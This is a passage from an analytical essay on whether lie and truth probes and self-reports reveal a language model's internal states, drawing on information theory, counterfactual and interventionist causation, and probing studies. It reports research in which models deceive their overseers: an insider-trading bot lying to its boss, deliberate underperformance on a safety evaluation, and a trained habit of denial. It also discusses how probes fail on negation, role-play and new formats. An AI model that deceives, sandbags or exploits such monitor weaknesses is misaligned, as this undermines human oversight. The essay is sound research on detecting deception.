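Her own answer is that natural signs are local. A sign belongs to a domain, a stretch of time or space over which the correlation continues for a reason. *Natural Signs* claims that this solves the reference class problem. *Tracking the Domains of Conventional Signs* extends the idea to language. Different speakers may produce the same words through very different causal routes, yet over a certain domain the words keep coinciding with the same kind of affair, and this is "no accident". By 2013 she had proposed, more specifically, that the relevant class consists of the samples that the animal or species using the signal has actually encountered.

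This suits probes rather well. The domain of a lie probe might be one model with one set of weights, on the kinds of prompt that resemble the probe's training data. Within that domain there is a reason for the correlation to continue, since the same weights keep producing the pattern. That reason no longer holds when the developer retrains the model. An arbitrary shape drawn through the space of prompts, such as a Star of David, would not be a domain, because nothing explains why a correlation should hold up to its edges and stop there.

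However, Millikan's condition that a correlation hold "for a reason" is weak. It excludes coincidences but allows correlations produced by a third factor. In the 200-item test, falsehood and role-play go together because the designer paired them, and they would continue to do so as long as she kept adding items of the same two sorts. The role-play detector's correlation with falsehood is therefore not a coincidence, so it meets the condition even though the detector does not respond to falsehood.

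In his reply to Millikan, Scarantino calls the 2013 proposal insightful and treats it as a case of his own theory. If the relevant frequencies are the ones that the user of the signal has sampled, then information is relative to that user's data, as his theory says all information is. In his view, sampled frequencies are only one kind of data, and often there are none. A bomb, for example, fizzes only once before it explodes. When Suzy's family learns from her mitten on the path that she is home from school, the fact that her violin recital ends at three may matter as much as any record of past mittens. He holds that we can say whether a signal and a state correlate only relative to certain data.

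To make this work, he has to give up the idea that a probability is a frequency. He favours views on which a probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, or the degree of belief that anyone with that evidence ought to have. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that changing the interpretation does not remove the problem, because versions of the logical and subjectivist interpretations, among others, have their own variants of it. The versions that avoid the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

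Hájek's argument seems to count against Scarantino's claim to have solved the problem. Even if the background data include the whole of the last table, something still has to determine whether the rational degree of belief about the medieval physician is 0.087 or 0.045. The usual advice, to use the narrowest class with good data, is sensible here but leaves open how much data is enough. Scarantino has shown something more modest but still useful. Once someone states the background data, people who disagree about what a reading means can see whether they disagree about the probe or about the cases.

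A probe's developer may have an easier problem than someone reading a single flag. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making a large number of predictions at once. They argue that scale helps, and that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce the second problem but cannot solve the first. A developer with millions of scored messages can check the probe's predictions on role-play, medical questions and many other groups. People could still dispute the prediction about the particular employee or model in question.

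### The information in the prompt

People often make a stronger claim than that a probe's verdict is informative. They say that the information is there in the activations and that the probe only reads it out. A theorem of Shannon's theory, the data processing inequality, shows how little this amounts to. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Anything computed from X can carry no more information about Y than X does. Once the weights are fixed, a model's activations are a function of the text it has processed so far, so they hold no more information about any label of that text than the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied this to BERT and ELMo, two language models from 2018 that researchers were probing for grammar. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the vectors contain as much information about a word's part of speech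 as the sentences do. The paper suggests that probing for linguistic properties may not be well-grounded.

The text and the weights also determine whether a model represents its own statement as false. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power could run the model on the prompt and work out the state. In Shannon's sense, the prompt therefore contains all the information about the state that the activations contain.

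The obvious reply is that nobody can read it there. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this reply into mathematics. They begin with a family V of functions that an observer is able to use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability assigned to the right answer that any function in V can reach, given X. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty that X brings about:

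I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can create usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it raises the amount an ordinary reader can use from about zero to a great deal.

A toy activation shows the same thing with a probe. Suppose it has two independent entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they agree. The activation determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No weighted sum of the two entries separates the pairs that agree from the pairs that differ, though a linear probe with a well-placed threshold could still classify three of the four possible pairs correctly. But usable information depends on the probabilities a probe assigns, and by that measure a linear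 probe can do no better on average than always answering 50%, so its usable information is 0. If a later layer appends the product of the two entries, a linear probe can determine the label from that product, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on short videos of moving digits. In one version the movement was deterministic, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and it could not be used to identify adjacent frames. When they restricted the observer to a particular image-predicting network, they could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart. In another experiment, they took features that an earlier method had trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of networks. Networks from a different family could often recover the attribute. Similarly, a linear probe's failure to find a property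 does not show that every other probe would fail.

More recent work keeps this framework and emphasizes that usable information is relative to the learner. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that how much a learner can use depends on its biases and flexibility as well as on the representation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" and uses a version for single cases, which compares the probability a predictor assigns to the right answer after seeing the input with the probability it would have assigned without it. As with Scarantino's measure, the result for a single case can be negative, meaning that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input in that case.

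The decoder is closest to receiver's knowledge, but it does not fit neatly under that category or under channel conditions, reference class or normal conditions. It concerns what the receiver can work out from a signal, and two people with the same knowledge may differ in that.

### Control tasks

A powerful decoder may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so that "walk" might always count as a preposition, and trained a probe to predict the tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

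A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the reasoning behind the method. Its technique, which uses prompts to draw out a property, scored 74.48% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels, so success in predicting them must come from the probe. That assumption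 is doubtful because a representation that preserves each word's identity contains everything needed to look up its random label.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's method, while *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to rule out a different shortcut. The probes in the 2026 paper predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another computation. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls at every layer in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and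 0.263 on another.

A probe can be highly selective and still detect the wrong property, so Barez and colleagues are too generous in describing high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. A linear probe that detects role-play, for example, would be highly selective because it would do badly on random labels and well on the 200-item test. The 2026 paper's shuffling within positions is closer to what a lie detector needs, because it holds fixed one property suspected of accompanying the target. The equivalent for a lie detector would be to shuffle the labels among statements that share a prompt, which requires a dataset with both lies and honest answers under each prompt.

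### Conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang also found that probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second. They suspected that probes could identify the word more easily from the first layer, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered the question by asking what a layer adds to something the probe already has. They train one probe on a baseline B, here the word's vector before the model has processed any context, and another on B together with the layer's activation. The difference in performance estimates

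I_V(activation → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, activation)

The older method trained one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, then subtracted the second probe's score from the first's. This lowers a layer's score when the layer discards information that the baseline contains. A layer that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than the baseline, even though it contained the information the baseline lacked. On ELMo, the older method gave the first layer 0.20 bits about coarse parts of speech and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that was not in the word itself lasted into much deeper layers than the older method had suggested.

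Conditioning on a baseline B is the experimental counterpart of Scarantino's background data. For a lie probe, B could be a description of the prompt, and the result would show what the activations add for a user who has already read that description. In the 200-item test, the activations would add nothing with any probe, because the prompt determines every label.

Hewitt and colleagues also answer the argument from the data processing inequality. They accept the theorem but deny that probing should estimate mutual information. In their view, a model's computation is useful when it makes a property easier to extract, and choosing a family V is a hypothesis about the form in which the property has become easier to extract. They take no position on which family is correct, and advise choosing one for reasons outside the theory.

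Someone who wants to monitor a model can choose any family of decoders that catches lies, but for a claim about what the model itself represents, the relevant decoder is the rest of the model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts any mutual information above zero as enough for a state to carry information about a feature, a standard that the example probe meets with its 0.006 bits. To call the state a representation, he also requires, among other conditions, that the system itself can exploit the information. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets even if its owner can use it only to soak up spilled milk, but that owner can't exploit the information. The rest of the model is also the relevant decoder for self-reports, because the later layers have to turn a state into words, and they may be unable to express a state that a linear probe reads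 easily.

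## Co-occurrence, dependence and bypassing

On Scarantino's theory, a probe that detects only role-play still carries information about falsehood as long as the two go together. Cohen and Meskin proposed a stricter definition in 2006, which considers what the probe would have done if the model had been telling the truth. Their definition uses no probabilities and leaves out what the receiver knows, which makes it the most direct challenge to the argument that a reading carries information only relative to a background.

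### The counterfactual theory

On this theory, the fact that x is F carries information about y's being G if and only if it is non-vacuously true that "if y were not G, then x would not have been F". In *Evolution and information*, Stegmann illustrates this with a doorbell that rings only when someone is at the door. The ring carries the information that someone is there because the bell would have been silent if nobody had come. Likewise, a probe's firing carries the information that the model represents its statement as false if the probe would not have fired had the model not represented it that way.

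The word "non-vacuously" excludes counterfactuals that are true only because their "if" clause is impossible. On the standard semantics, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, a counterfactual is true if the rest of it holds in the possible worlds most like the actual one in which the "if" clause is true. If the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the counterfactual counts as true automatically. Without this restriction, every signal would carry the information that 7 is prime, because 7 could not have failed to be prime. Cohen and Meskin accept the consequence that nothing carries information about a necessary truth. A probe could still carry the information that a model represents 7 as prime, since the model might not have done so.

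Cohen and Meskin, like Dretske, consider only events that actually happened, so a false alarm carries no information that the model lied. But they do not require certainty, as he does. The counterfactual concerns only the nearest alternatives, so it can be true of a probe that goes wrong in more distant ones. If a probe misfires on translated text but works on ordinary questions, its firing on an ordinary lie can still carry information. The theory is less helpful where chance is involved. A model usually chooses each word by a weighted random draw, so it might have produced the words "I am lying" even in a different state, which means it isn't true that the model would not have produced them.

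Dretske had come close to this view himself. Scarantino points out that the 1981 book contains a second definition, without k. On that definition, a signal carries information about a state if it is a law that the signal would not have occurred without the state. Cohen and Meskin keep the counterfactual but don't require it to be a law.

Leaving out k removes the circularity that critics found in Dretske's main definition. Cohen and Meskin doubt Dretske's claim that ordinary ways of thinking support k, and they see no reason why a technical notion should follow ordinary thinking anyway. If they are right, whether a probe's firing depended on the falsehood is a fact about that firing, and it holds without anyone specifying a background. The second premise of the argument for relativity, that conditional probabilities and counterfactuals have definite values only given a background, would then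 be false of counterfactuals.

### The shell game without k

Dretske's shell game is a difficult case for the theory. Under the theory, the fact that shell 3 is empty carries the information that the peanut is under shell 4 only if shell 3 would not have been empty had the peanut not been under shell 4.

Stegmann, following Scarantino's 2008 objection, judges this counterfactual false. If the peanut had not been under shell 4, it might have been under shell 1 or 2, and shell 3 would have been empty anyway. The empty shell would then carry no information about shell 4, even for the player who saw the first two shells. Cohen and Meskin hold instead that both players receive the information that the peanut is under shell 4, but that only the first player comes to know it, because she also received information from shells 1 and 2.

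Both verdicts apply the same definition to different sets of alternatives. The counterfactual is true if shells 1 and 2 remain empty in the alternatives considered, because the peanut could then only have moved to shell 3, but it is false if the peanut could have been anywhere. Scarantino's deeper objection is that the theory does not determine which alternatives to consider, so the counterfactual has no definite truth value until someone chooses them.

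How the signal is described also matters. Suppose the game ends as soon as someone finds the peanut. If the peanut had been under shell 1, nobody would have lifted shell 3. The fact that shell 3 is empty would still not depend on the peanut being under shell 4, but the fact that a player lifts shell 3 and finds it empty would depend on it. Describing the signal in this second way rescues Cohen and Meskin's verdict, but only by relying on the rule about when the game ends, which is another background fact.

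Cohen and Meskin reply to worries about context in general by agreeing that people's judgements about counterfactuals vary with context, but maintaining that there can still be facts about which counterfactuals are true, independent of anyone's beliefs. They are right about this independence. Whether shells 1 and 2 are empty, for example, is a fact about the table, whatever a player believes. But Lewis himself allowed that context and interest affect which similarities matter most in comparing worlds, so his semantics does not pick out one set of alternatives for every purpose.

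Cohen and Meskin's definition therefore still has a background, but it is now whatever stays the same while one imagines the state being different, rather than what the receiver knew, as in Dretske's definition. This is an improvement for anyone who wants to explain knowledge in terms of information, because nobody has to know the background facts. It also makes the background more like Dretske's channel conditions than like the receiver's knowledge. But the second premise still holds, because whether the counterfactual about shell 3 is true depends on what one holds fixed.

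Another critic, the philosopher Hilmi Demir, objected that the theory mishandles conjunctions, because it allows a signal to carry the information that A and B without carrying the information that B. Suppose the role-play detector fires on a statement that the model makes in character and represents as false. Suppose also that the easiest way for "in character and false" to have failed was for the role-play prompt to be missing. The detector would then not have fired if the conjunction had failed, so its firing carries the information that the model is in character and represents its statement as false. But if the model had stayed in character and told the truth, the detector would still have fired, so its firing does not carry the information that the model represents its statement as false.

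This cannot happen on Dretske's definition if each part was uncertain beforehand, because whatever makes a conjunction certain makes both parts certain. A defender of the counterfactual theory could accept the result and add that the detector never responded to falsehood. That seems a reasonable description of the mechanism, but it means that users cannot freely draw conclusions from information in this sense.

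### Preemption

Sometimes a state produces a reading that something else would have produced anyway. Suppose a model has a state that registers that its statement is false, and this state leads it to answer "yes" when someone asks whether it is lying. Suppose also that, without the state, the model would have guessed "yes" from the role-play prompt. The state caused the answer, but the answer does not counterfactually depend on it.

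Philosophers call this preemption because the actual cause acts before the back-up can. Hitchcock (2007) describes how it is a problem for the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, on which one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. Many philosophers have taken preemption to show that causation can occur without this kind of dependence.

Cohen and Meskin discuss a thermometer that an angel would make read 70°F if the room were at any other temperature. On their theory, its reading does not carry the information that the room is at 70°F, though it may carry the information that either the room is at 70°F or an angel intervened. They can accept this result because they are defining information, and they expect supporters of their theory to agree with Dretske that carrying information is not a causal relation. The result seems right for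 someone trying to find out the temperature, since the thermometer would have read 70°F even in a freezing room.

Maudlin (2004) uses a more elaborate example to show how much a counterfactual can depend on its surroundings. One particle, Q, collides with another, P. The area is full of devices that track Q's path, each set to launch a replacement if Q goes off course. Maudlin argues that we cannot tell what would have happened if Q had not hit P, because we don't know exactly how the devices work or how Q would have missed.

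Both problems arise for internal states. Other mechanisms may be ready to produce the same report, and a model can fail to represent its statement as false in many ways. It might represent the statement as true or as part of a story, or it might not represent whether the statement is true. A probe might have fired in some of these cases but not in others.

Preemption can also mislead an experimenter. If she removes the state and the answer is still "yes", she may conclude that the state played no part in it. To discover its role, she would have to stop the model from guessing from the prompt and then vary the state. The answer would then depend on the state, which matters to someone studying how the model produces its reports. A user who wants to rely on those reports should care more that the answer doesn't depend on the state when the model can guess, because under a role-play prompt this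 model would answer "yes" whether or not it was lying.

### Observing a state and setting it

All these cases involve imagining that a state was different, but sometimes a researcher can actually change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the history of this idea in philosophy. In 1993 Menzies and Price proposed a theory of causation based on what a free agent could bring about. Free action proved an inadequate basis, and later versions, including those of Judea Pearl and James Woodward, use interventions instead. Woodward (2000) describes an intervention as an idealized experimental manipulation, a causal process that comes from outside and changes the variable of interest.

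Pearl represents a system as a set of equations, each showing how one variable depends on its causes. To intervene on S, one replaces the equation for S with a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. He writes the resulting probability of a reading as P(R | do(S = 1)), to distinguish it from P(R | S = 1), the probability of the reading among cases where S happens to be 1. Woodward instead lists conditions that a manipulation must meet, including that it affect R only through S and that it not be correlated with other causes of R. Pearl's intervention meets these conditions automatically in the equations, but a researcher who manipulates a real model has to check whether her manipulation met them.

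Interventions also help with a puzzle about counterfactuals in deterministic systems. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) considers someone who could have chosen differently. It seems that if she had, no law of nature would have been broken, and that the beginning of the universe would have been the same. But if the laws are deterministic, the standard theories must reject one of these claims. Gallow takes both to be true when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice.

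A language model is a small deterministic system of this sort, apart from the random draw of each word. If one of its states had been different, either the text or the weights would have been different, or the computation would have departed from its normal arithmetic somewhere. A researcher can rewrite the prompt, which changes the state's causes and probably much else, or overwrite an activation, which breaks the normal computation at one point and lets the rest run as usual. Overwriting an activation is close to the small miracle in Lewis's semantics.

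### Three small models

Three simple models show how an intervention can reveal what observation may not. In each, S is the state, R is the reading and C is a background condition such as a role-play prompt. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

In model (a), C is a fair coin, and S and R each copy it with probability 0.95, independently of each other. They agree when both copy correctly or both go wrong, so the probability of agreement is

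0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The mutual information between the state S and the reading R is 0.55 bits, so an observer can infer a good deal about the state from the reading. R is 1 in 90.5% of the cases where S is 1. But if a researcher sets S to 1 from outside, R is 1 only half the time, its overall rate without the intervention, because R gets its value from C.

Now suppose that C is always 1, as it would be if someone tested the model only on role-play prompts. S and R are then each 1 with probability 0.95, and they still agree 90.5% of the time. But their mutual information is 0, because R is just as likely to be 1 whether S is 1 or 0. They agree only because both are nearly always 1. A probe could therefore have the same accuracy in two tests and be informative in only one of them.

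In model (b), S is a fair coin and R copies it with probability 0.905. S and R are both 1 in 45.25% of cases, both 0 in 45.25%, and differ in each of the two possible ways in 4.75%. Model (a) gives the same proportions, so merely observing S and R cannot distinguish the two models, but a researcher can easily do so by setting S. In model (b), R is 1 in 90.5% of cases when she sets S to 1 and in 9.5% when she sets it to 0.

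Recording C as well does not always show whether S affects R. In model (a), knowing S does not help predict R once C is known. The same would be true if S caused C and C caused R, with C and R each copying its cause with probability 0.95. That arrangement gives the same frequencies for all three variables, but setting S would now change R. If C is a prompt, this arrangement is impossible because the prompt comes before the state. But C could be either a cause or an effect of S if it is another pattern in the activations, such as one that registers disobedience.

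On Cohen and Meskin's theory, R carries information about S in model (b), if one ignores the noise, because R would have been different if S had been. In model (a), the answer again depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose that the copying is perfect and all three variables are 1. If S had been 0 with C unchanged, R would still have been 1. But one could also reason backwards that S would have been 0 only if C had been 0, in which case R would have been 0 too. The usual readings of counterfactuals exclude such backtracking. On those readings, the theory implies that a falling barometer carries no information about the coming storm, because low pressure causes both. Anyone who rejects this result has to allow some backtracking, and then the role-play detector also counts as carrying information.

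In model (c), R equals S when C is absent and 0 when C is present. A trained habit of denial might work like this. The model reports a state whenever it has one, unless the prompt triggers the habit, in which case it always answers no.

| Model and background | S and R agree | Mutual information | R is 1 when S is set to 1 | R is 1 when S is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a), C varies | 90.5% | 0.55 bits | 50% | 50% |
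| (a), C always present | 90.5% | 0 bits | 95% | 95% |
| (b) | 90.5% | 0.55 bits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| (c), C always absent | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 0% |
| (c), C always present | 50% | 0 bits | 0% | 0% |

The agreement and mutual information for model (c) are calculated with S as a fair coin. In this model, even whether R causally depends on S changes with the background. Intervening on S without the triggering prompt shows that R follows it perfectly, while the same intervention under that prompt has no effect on R. Both results are correct for the conditions tested, but neither justifies an unqualified claim that the report does or does not depend on the state.

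A "yes" is also more informative than a "no" here. Because R is 1 only when S is 1, a "yes" is conclusive even for a user who cannot see whether C is present. But if C is present in half of all cases, regardless of S, one "no" in three comes from a model that is in the state. If C is present in only 10% of cases, the proportion rises to 47%, and a "no" is nearly worthless.

### Invariance

In Woodward's sense, a relationship is invariant under a change if it still holds when the change occurs. In model (c), the rule "R equals S" is invariant under any intervention on S as long as C is absent, but it fails when C is present. Woodward contrasts invariance with the usual idea of a law of nature, because a generalization can be invariant within one domain and have exceptions outside it, and because invariance comes in degrees.

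For probes and self-reports, knowing the range of conditions over which a dependence holds is more helpful than knowing only whether it exists. One probe's dependence on falsehood might hold across changes of topic, language and system prompt, while another's might hold only across changes of topic. Someone about to use a probe in a new setting has better reason to choose the first. Researchers can test this range by intervening on the state again under each new condition.

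It is tempting to think that a fuller description would remove the relativity altogether. Model (c) obeys a single equation,

R = S × (1 − C)

which holds whether C is present or not. By including C as a variable, the equation turns what looked like a background condition into part of the relationship. With a real language model one could go further, since the whole computation is a known function of the weights and the text. For a thermometer, nobody could list everything that might interfere.

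This would remove ignorance about the background, but a user who asks whether R would have changed with S would still have to choose a value of C, because the equation gives an answer for each one. If she wants an average over all cases, she needs to know how common C is. For example, when S is a fair coin and C is independent of it, the same mechanism gives R 0.76 bits of information about S if C is present in 10% of cases, 0.31 bits if it is present in half, and 0.05 bits if it is present in 90%.

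### Causal bypassing

An intervention on S separates models (a) and (b) only if it affects R only through S. This condition is hard to meet in research on whether language models can introspect. The usual experiment changes a model's internal state, by further training, altering the prompt or adding a vector to the activations, and checks whether the model's report changes to match. A matching report does not establish that the report is grounded if the intervention could also have affected it by another route.

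The researcher hopes that the intervention changes the state and that the state then changes the report. But the intervention may also change the report by a path that does not go through the state. For example, training a model to take risks might give it a preference for risky options and, separately, make it more likely to describe itself as bold. The description would be accurate, but the preference would not have caused it. Since November 2025, researchers have called this causal bypassing.

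In effect, the intervention takes the place of C in model (a). It causes both the state and the report, and that is why they agree. The experiment may therefore be no better evidence of dependence than observing that the two go together, even though the researcher acted on the model from outside. She manipulated the state but did not meet Woodward's condition that the manipulation affect the report only through the state.

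A report of this kind would probably fail in new settings. The model in the example describes itself as bold because training changed how it talks. If a later prompt made it cautious, it might still call itself bold, because nothing would connect the change to its description. A grounded report would change with the state, whatever caused the change, as long as the path from state to report still worked.

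In principle, a researcher can separate the two paths by blocking the one that runs through the state. She applies the intervention while holding the state at its original value, and checks whether the report still changes. Suppose a model reports some state in 10% of trials before an intervention and in 70% afterwards. If it still reports the state in 50% of trials when she holds the state fixed, then 40 of the 60 percentage points of increase bypassed the state. The state contributed the other 20 points, given that the other path was already operating, so the report is partly grounded and partly bypassed.

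But blocking the state is itself an intervention, so it has to be precise too. Suppose the score on a direction w measures the state, and the score on another direction u measures something else that influences the report, such as a readiness to give dramatic answers. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the first score by w · v and the second by u · v. With w = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (2, 0), a researcher raises the first score by 2, as she intended, but also raises the second by 1.2. If the report changes, she cannot tell which increase caused it.

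In this example she could choose v = (2, −1.5) instead, which still raises the first score by 2 but leaves the second unchanged, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0. But she can do this only for influences she already knows about, and a real activation has thousands of entries. The later layers are also nonlinear, so a change that leaves a score the same at this layer may alter it at a later one. Measuring the state accurately before and after the intervention is not enough either, since that would show that the state changed but not that everything else stayed the same.

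Without such precision, researchers have to judge whether an intervention changes the state without creating another plausible route to an accurate report of it. Training a model to be bold is a poor choice, because the training examples could easily affect how it talks about boldness. Adding a vector for "ocean" and asking the model whether anything was added seems better, because "ocean" has no obvious connection with being tampered with. Critics of concept injection dispute whether even this avoids a bypass.

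## What a linear probe's reading depends on

A model's self-report can fail to depend on the state it describes, because many other things influence what the model writes. This is less of a problem for a linear probe, which takes an activation h and returns w · h + b. The probe's score depends on the activation by definition. If h moves along the direction w, the score changes with it, on any prompt and in any model.

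An activation can also change without affecting the score. With the earlier weights, w = (0.5, 1, 2), adding (2, −1, 0) to an activation changes two of its three entries but not the score, because 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. A real activation has thousands of entries, so any one probe misses nearly all the ways it could change.

The user wants to know about the state that the probe's label names, such as deception. The reading depends on that state only if the state affects where the activation lies along w. Fitting the probe doesn't guarantee this, because it finds the direction that best separates the two classes of training examples, however they happen to differ. The dispute about probes concerns this link between the state and the activation, since the link between activation and score is undisputed.

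Researchers usually test what a linear probe's reading depends on by changing a background condition, such as the grammar, topic or prompt, and checking whether the readings still agree with the labels.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. They gave the 60-layer LLaMA 30B thousands of true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts, and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. Their probe was a small neural network, so it could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. After training on the other subjects, it correctly classified about 82% of the statements about scientific facts.

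They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The probes in the last column did only slightly better than chance, even though their training data included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

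A probe that responded only to truth would have scored about 82% on the negated facts as well. A probe that ignored "not" would have classified each negated statement the same way as the original, so it would have been right only where it had been wrong before, about 18% of the time. The scores in the middle column fall between these figures, so the reading probably depended in part on something that stays the same when "not" reverses the truth of a sentence. One candidate is how often the sentence's main words occur together.

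More labelled data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could solve the problem. In a shorter essay, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they list properties that might coincide with truth in a training set. A probe could detect that a sentence is true and contains no negation, true and easy to verify online, or true and commonly believed. Experimenters can rule out some of these, for example by using true statements that few people believe. But they can use only statements they know how to label, so they cannot separate being true from being true and verifiable. This matters because people often most want a truth probe for statements that nobody has been able to verify.

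The same difficulty arises with other instruments. People trust a thermometer even at temperatures where they can't check it against anything else, because they understand how it works. Similarly, understanding why an activation lies where it does along w would help a probe's users more than another thousand labelled sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, a method developed by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probe's probabilities for the two must add up to about 1, and neither may be close to one half. The probes met these conditions but were only 50% to 57% accurate. A probe can meet both conditions by tracking any property that, like truth, changes between a statement and its negation. For example, a probe that assigned 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence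 with it would meet them perfectly, unless the experimenter first removed that difference from the activations.

A probe's failure on negation does not show that the model fails on it too. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that process negation correctly, even though the models often answer questions involving negation wrongly. The models' late layers promoted simple shortcuts, and disabling the parts responsible greatly improved accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann probed only the last few layers of LLaMA 30B, so probing an earlier layer might have worked better, though their model was older and may work differently.

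### From falsehood to deception

A safety team usually wants to detect deception rather than falsehood. A model that makes an honest mistake says something false without deceiving anyone. Conversely, *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false.

A widely used deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. According to Natarajan and colleagues, who built on the method, the Apollo researchers insert a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth," as the model's reply after each of two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person. The researchers then train a logistic regression to tell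 from the activations which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the training data includes activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the rest of the sentence.

The replies are therefore the same in both classes, and only the instruction differs. In the training data, "deceptive" means that the model was told to play a deceptive person.

The test settings were quite different from the training prompts. In one, Llama 3.3 70B acts as a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in such settings. Nobody tells the trading bot to lie, so these results are good evidence that the probe detects more than the wording of its training prompts.

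The probe also made mistakes, sometimes firing on completely honest replies. Some errors came from aggregation, the step that combines token scores into one score for the whole reply. Suppose a 100-token reply contains a short lie, and five tokens score 4 while the other 95 score −0.5. The average is −0.275, lower than that of an honest reply whose tokens all score 0. Natarajan and colleagues also cite later work in which probes of this type often flagged fiction and role-play.

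When Natarajan and colleagues used the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a set of lies that the model was explicitly prompted to tell, but only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise say. Probes trained on part of each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In nearly every setting, some direction separated honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, but it was often not the direction that the standard prompts had produced.

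The training prompts explained most of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the choice of training facts 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The evidence supports only their claim that the probes don't detect content. The replies are the same in both classes, so the facts cannot distinguish the classes, and the choice of facts should matter little. Changing the prompts changes the difference between the classes. The results would look the same if the probes detected an instruction to act dishonestly instead of an intention to deceive.

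In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model was prompted to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts about overt lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may treat a true answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

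They also trained probes on prompts about 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies and concealment. Picking the best probe for each test set raised the average AUROC to 0.797, though this overstates what a user could expect because the choice relied on the test results. In a fairer test, they generated new examples of each kind, and the probe for that kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16. A user who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore get a better reading, so the expected kind is another background condition.

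### Changing the topic, the prompt and the style

Testing a probe only on new topics may be too easy. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies told by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Every probe perfectly detected lies about the two subjects it wasn't trained on. But the lies followed the same template in every subject, and *Rift* warns that the probes may have learned the template, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to lies in another format.

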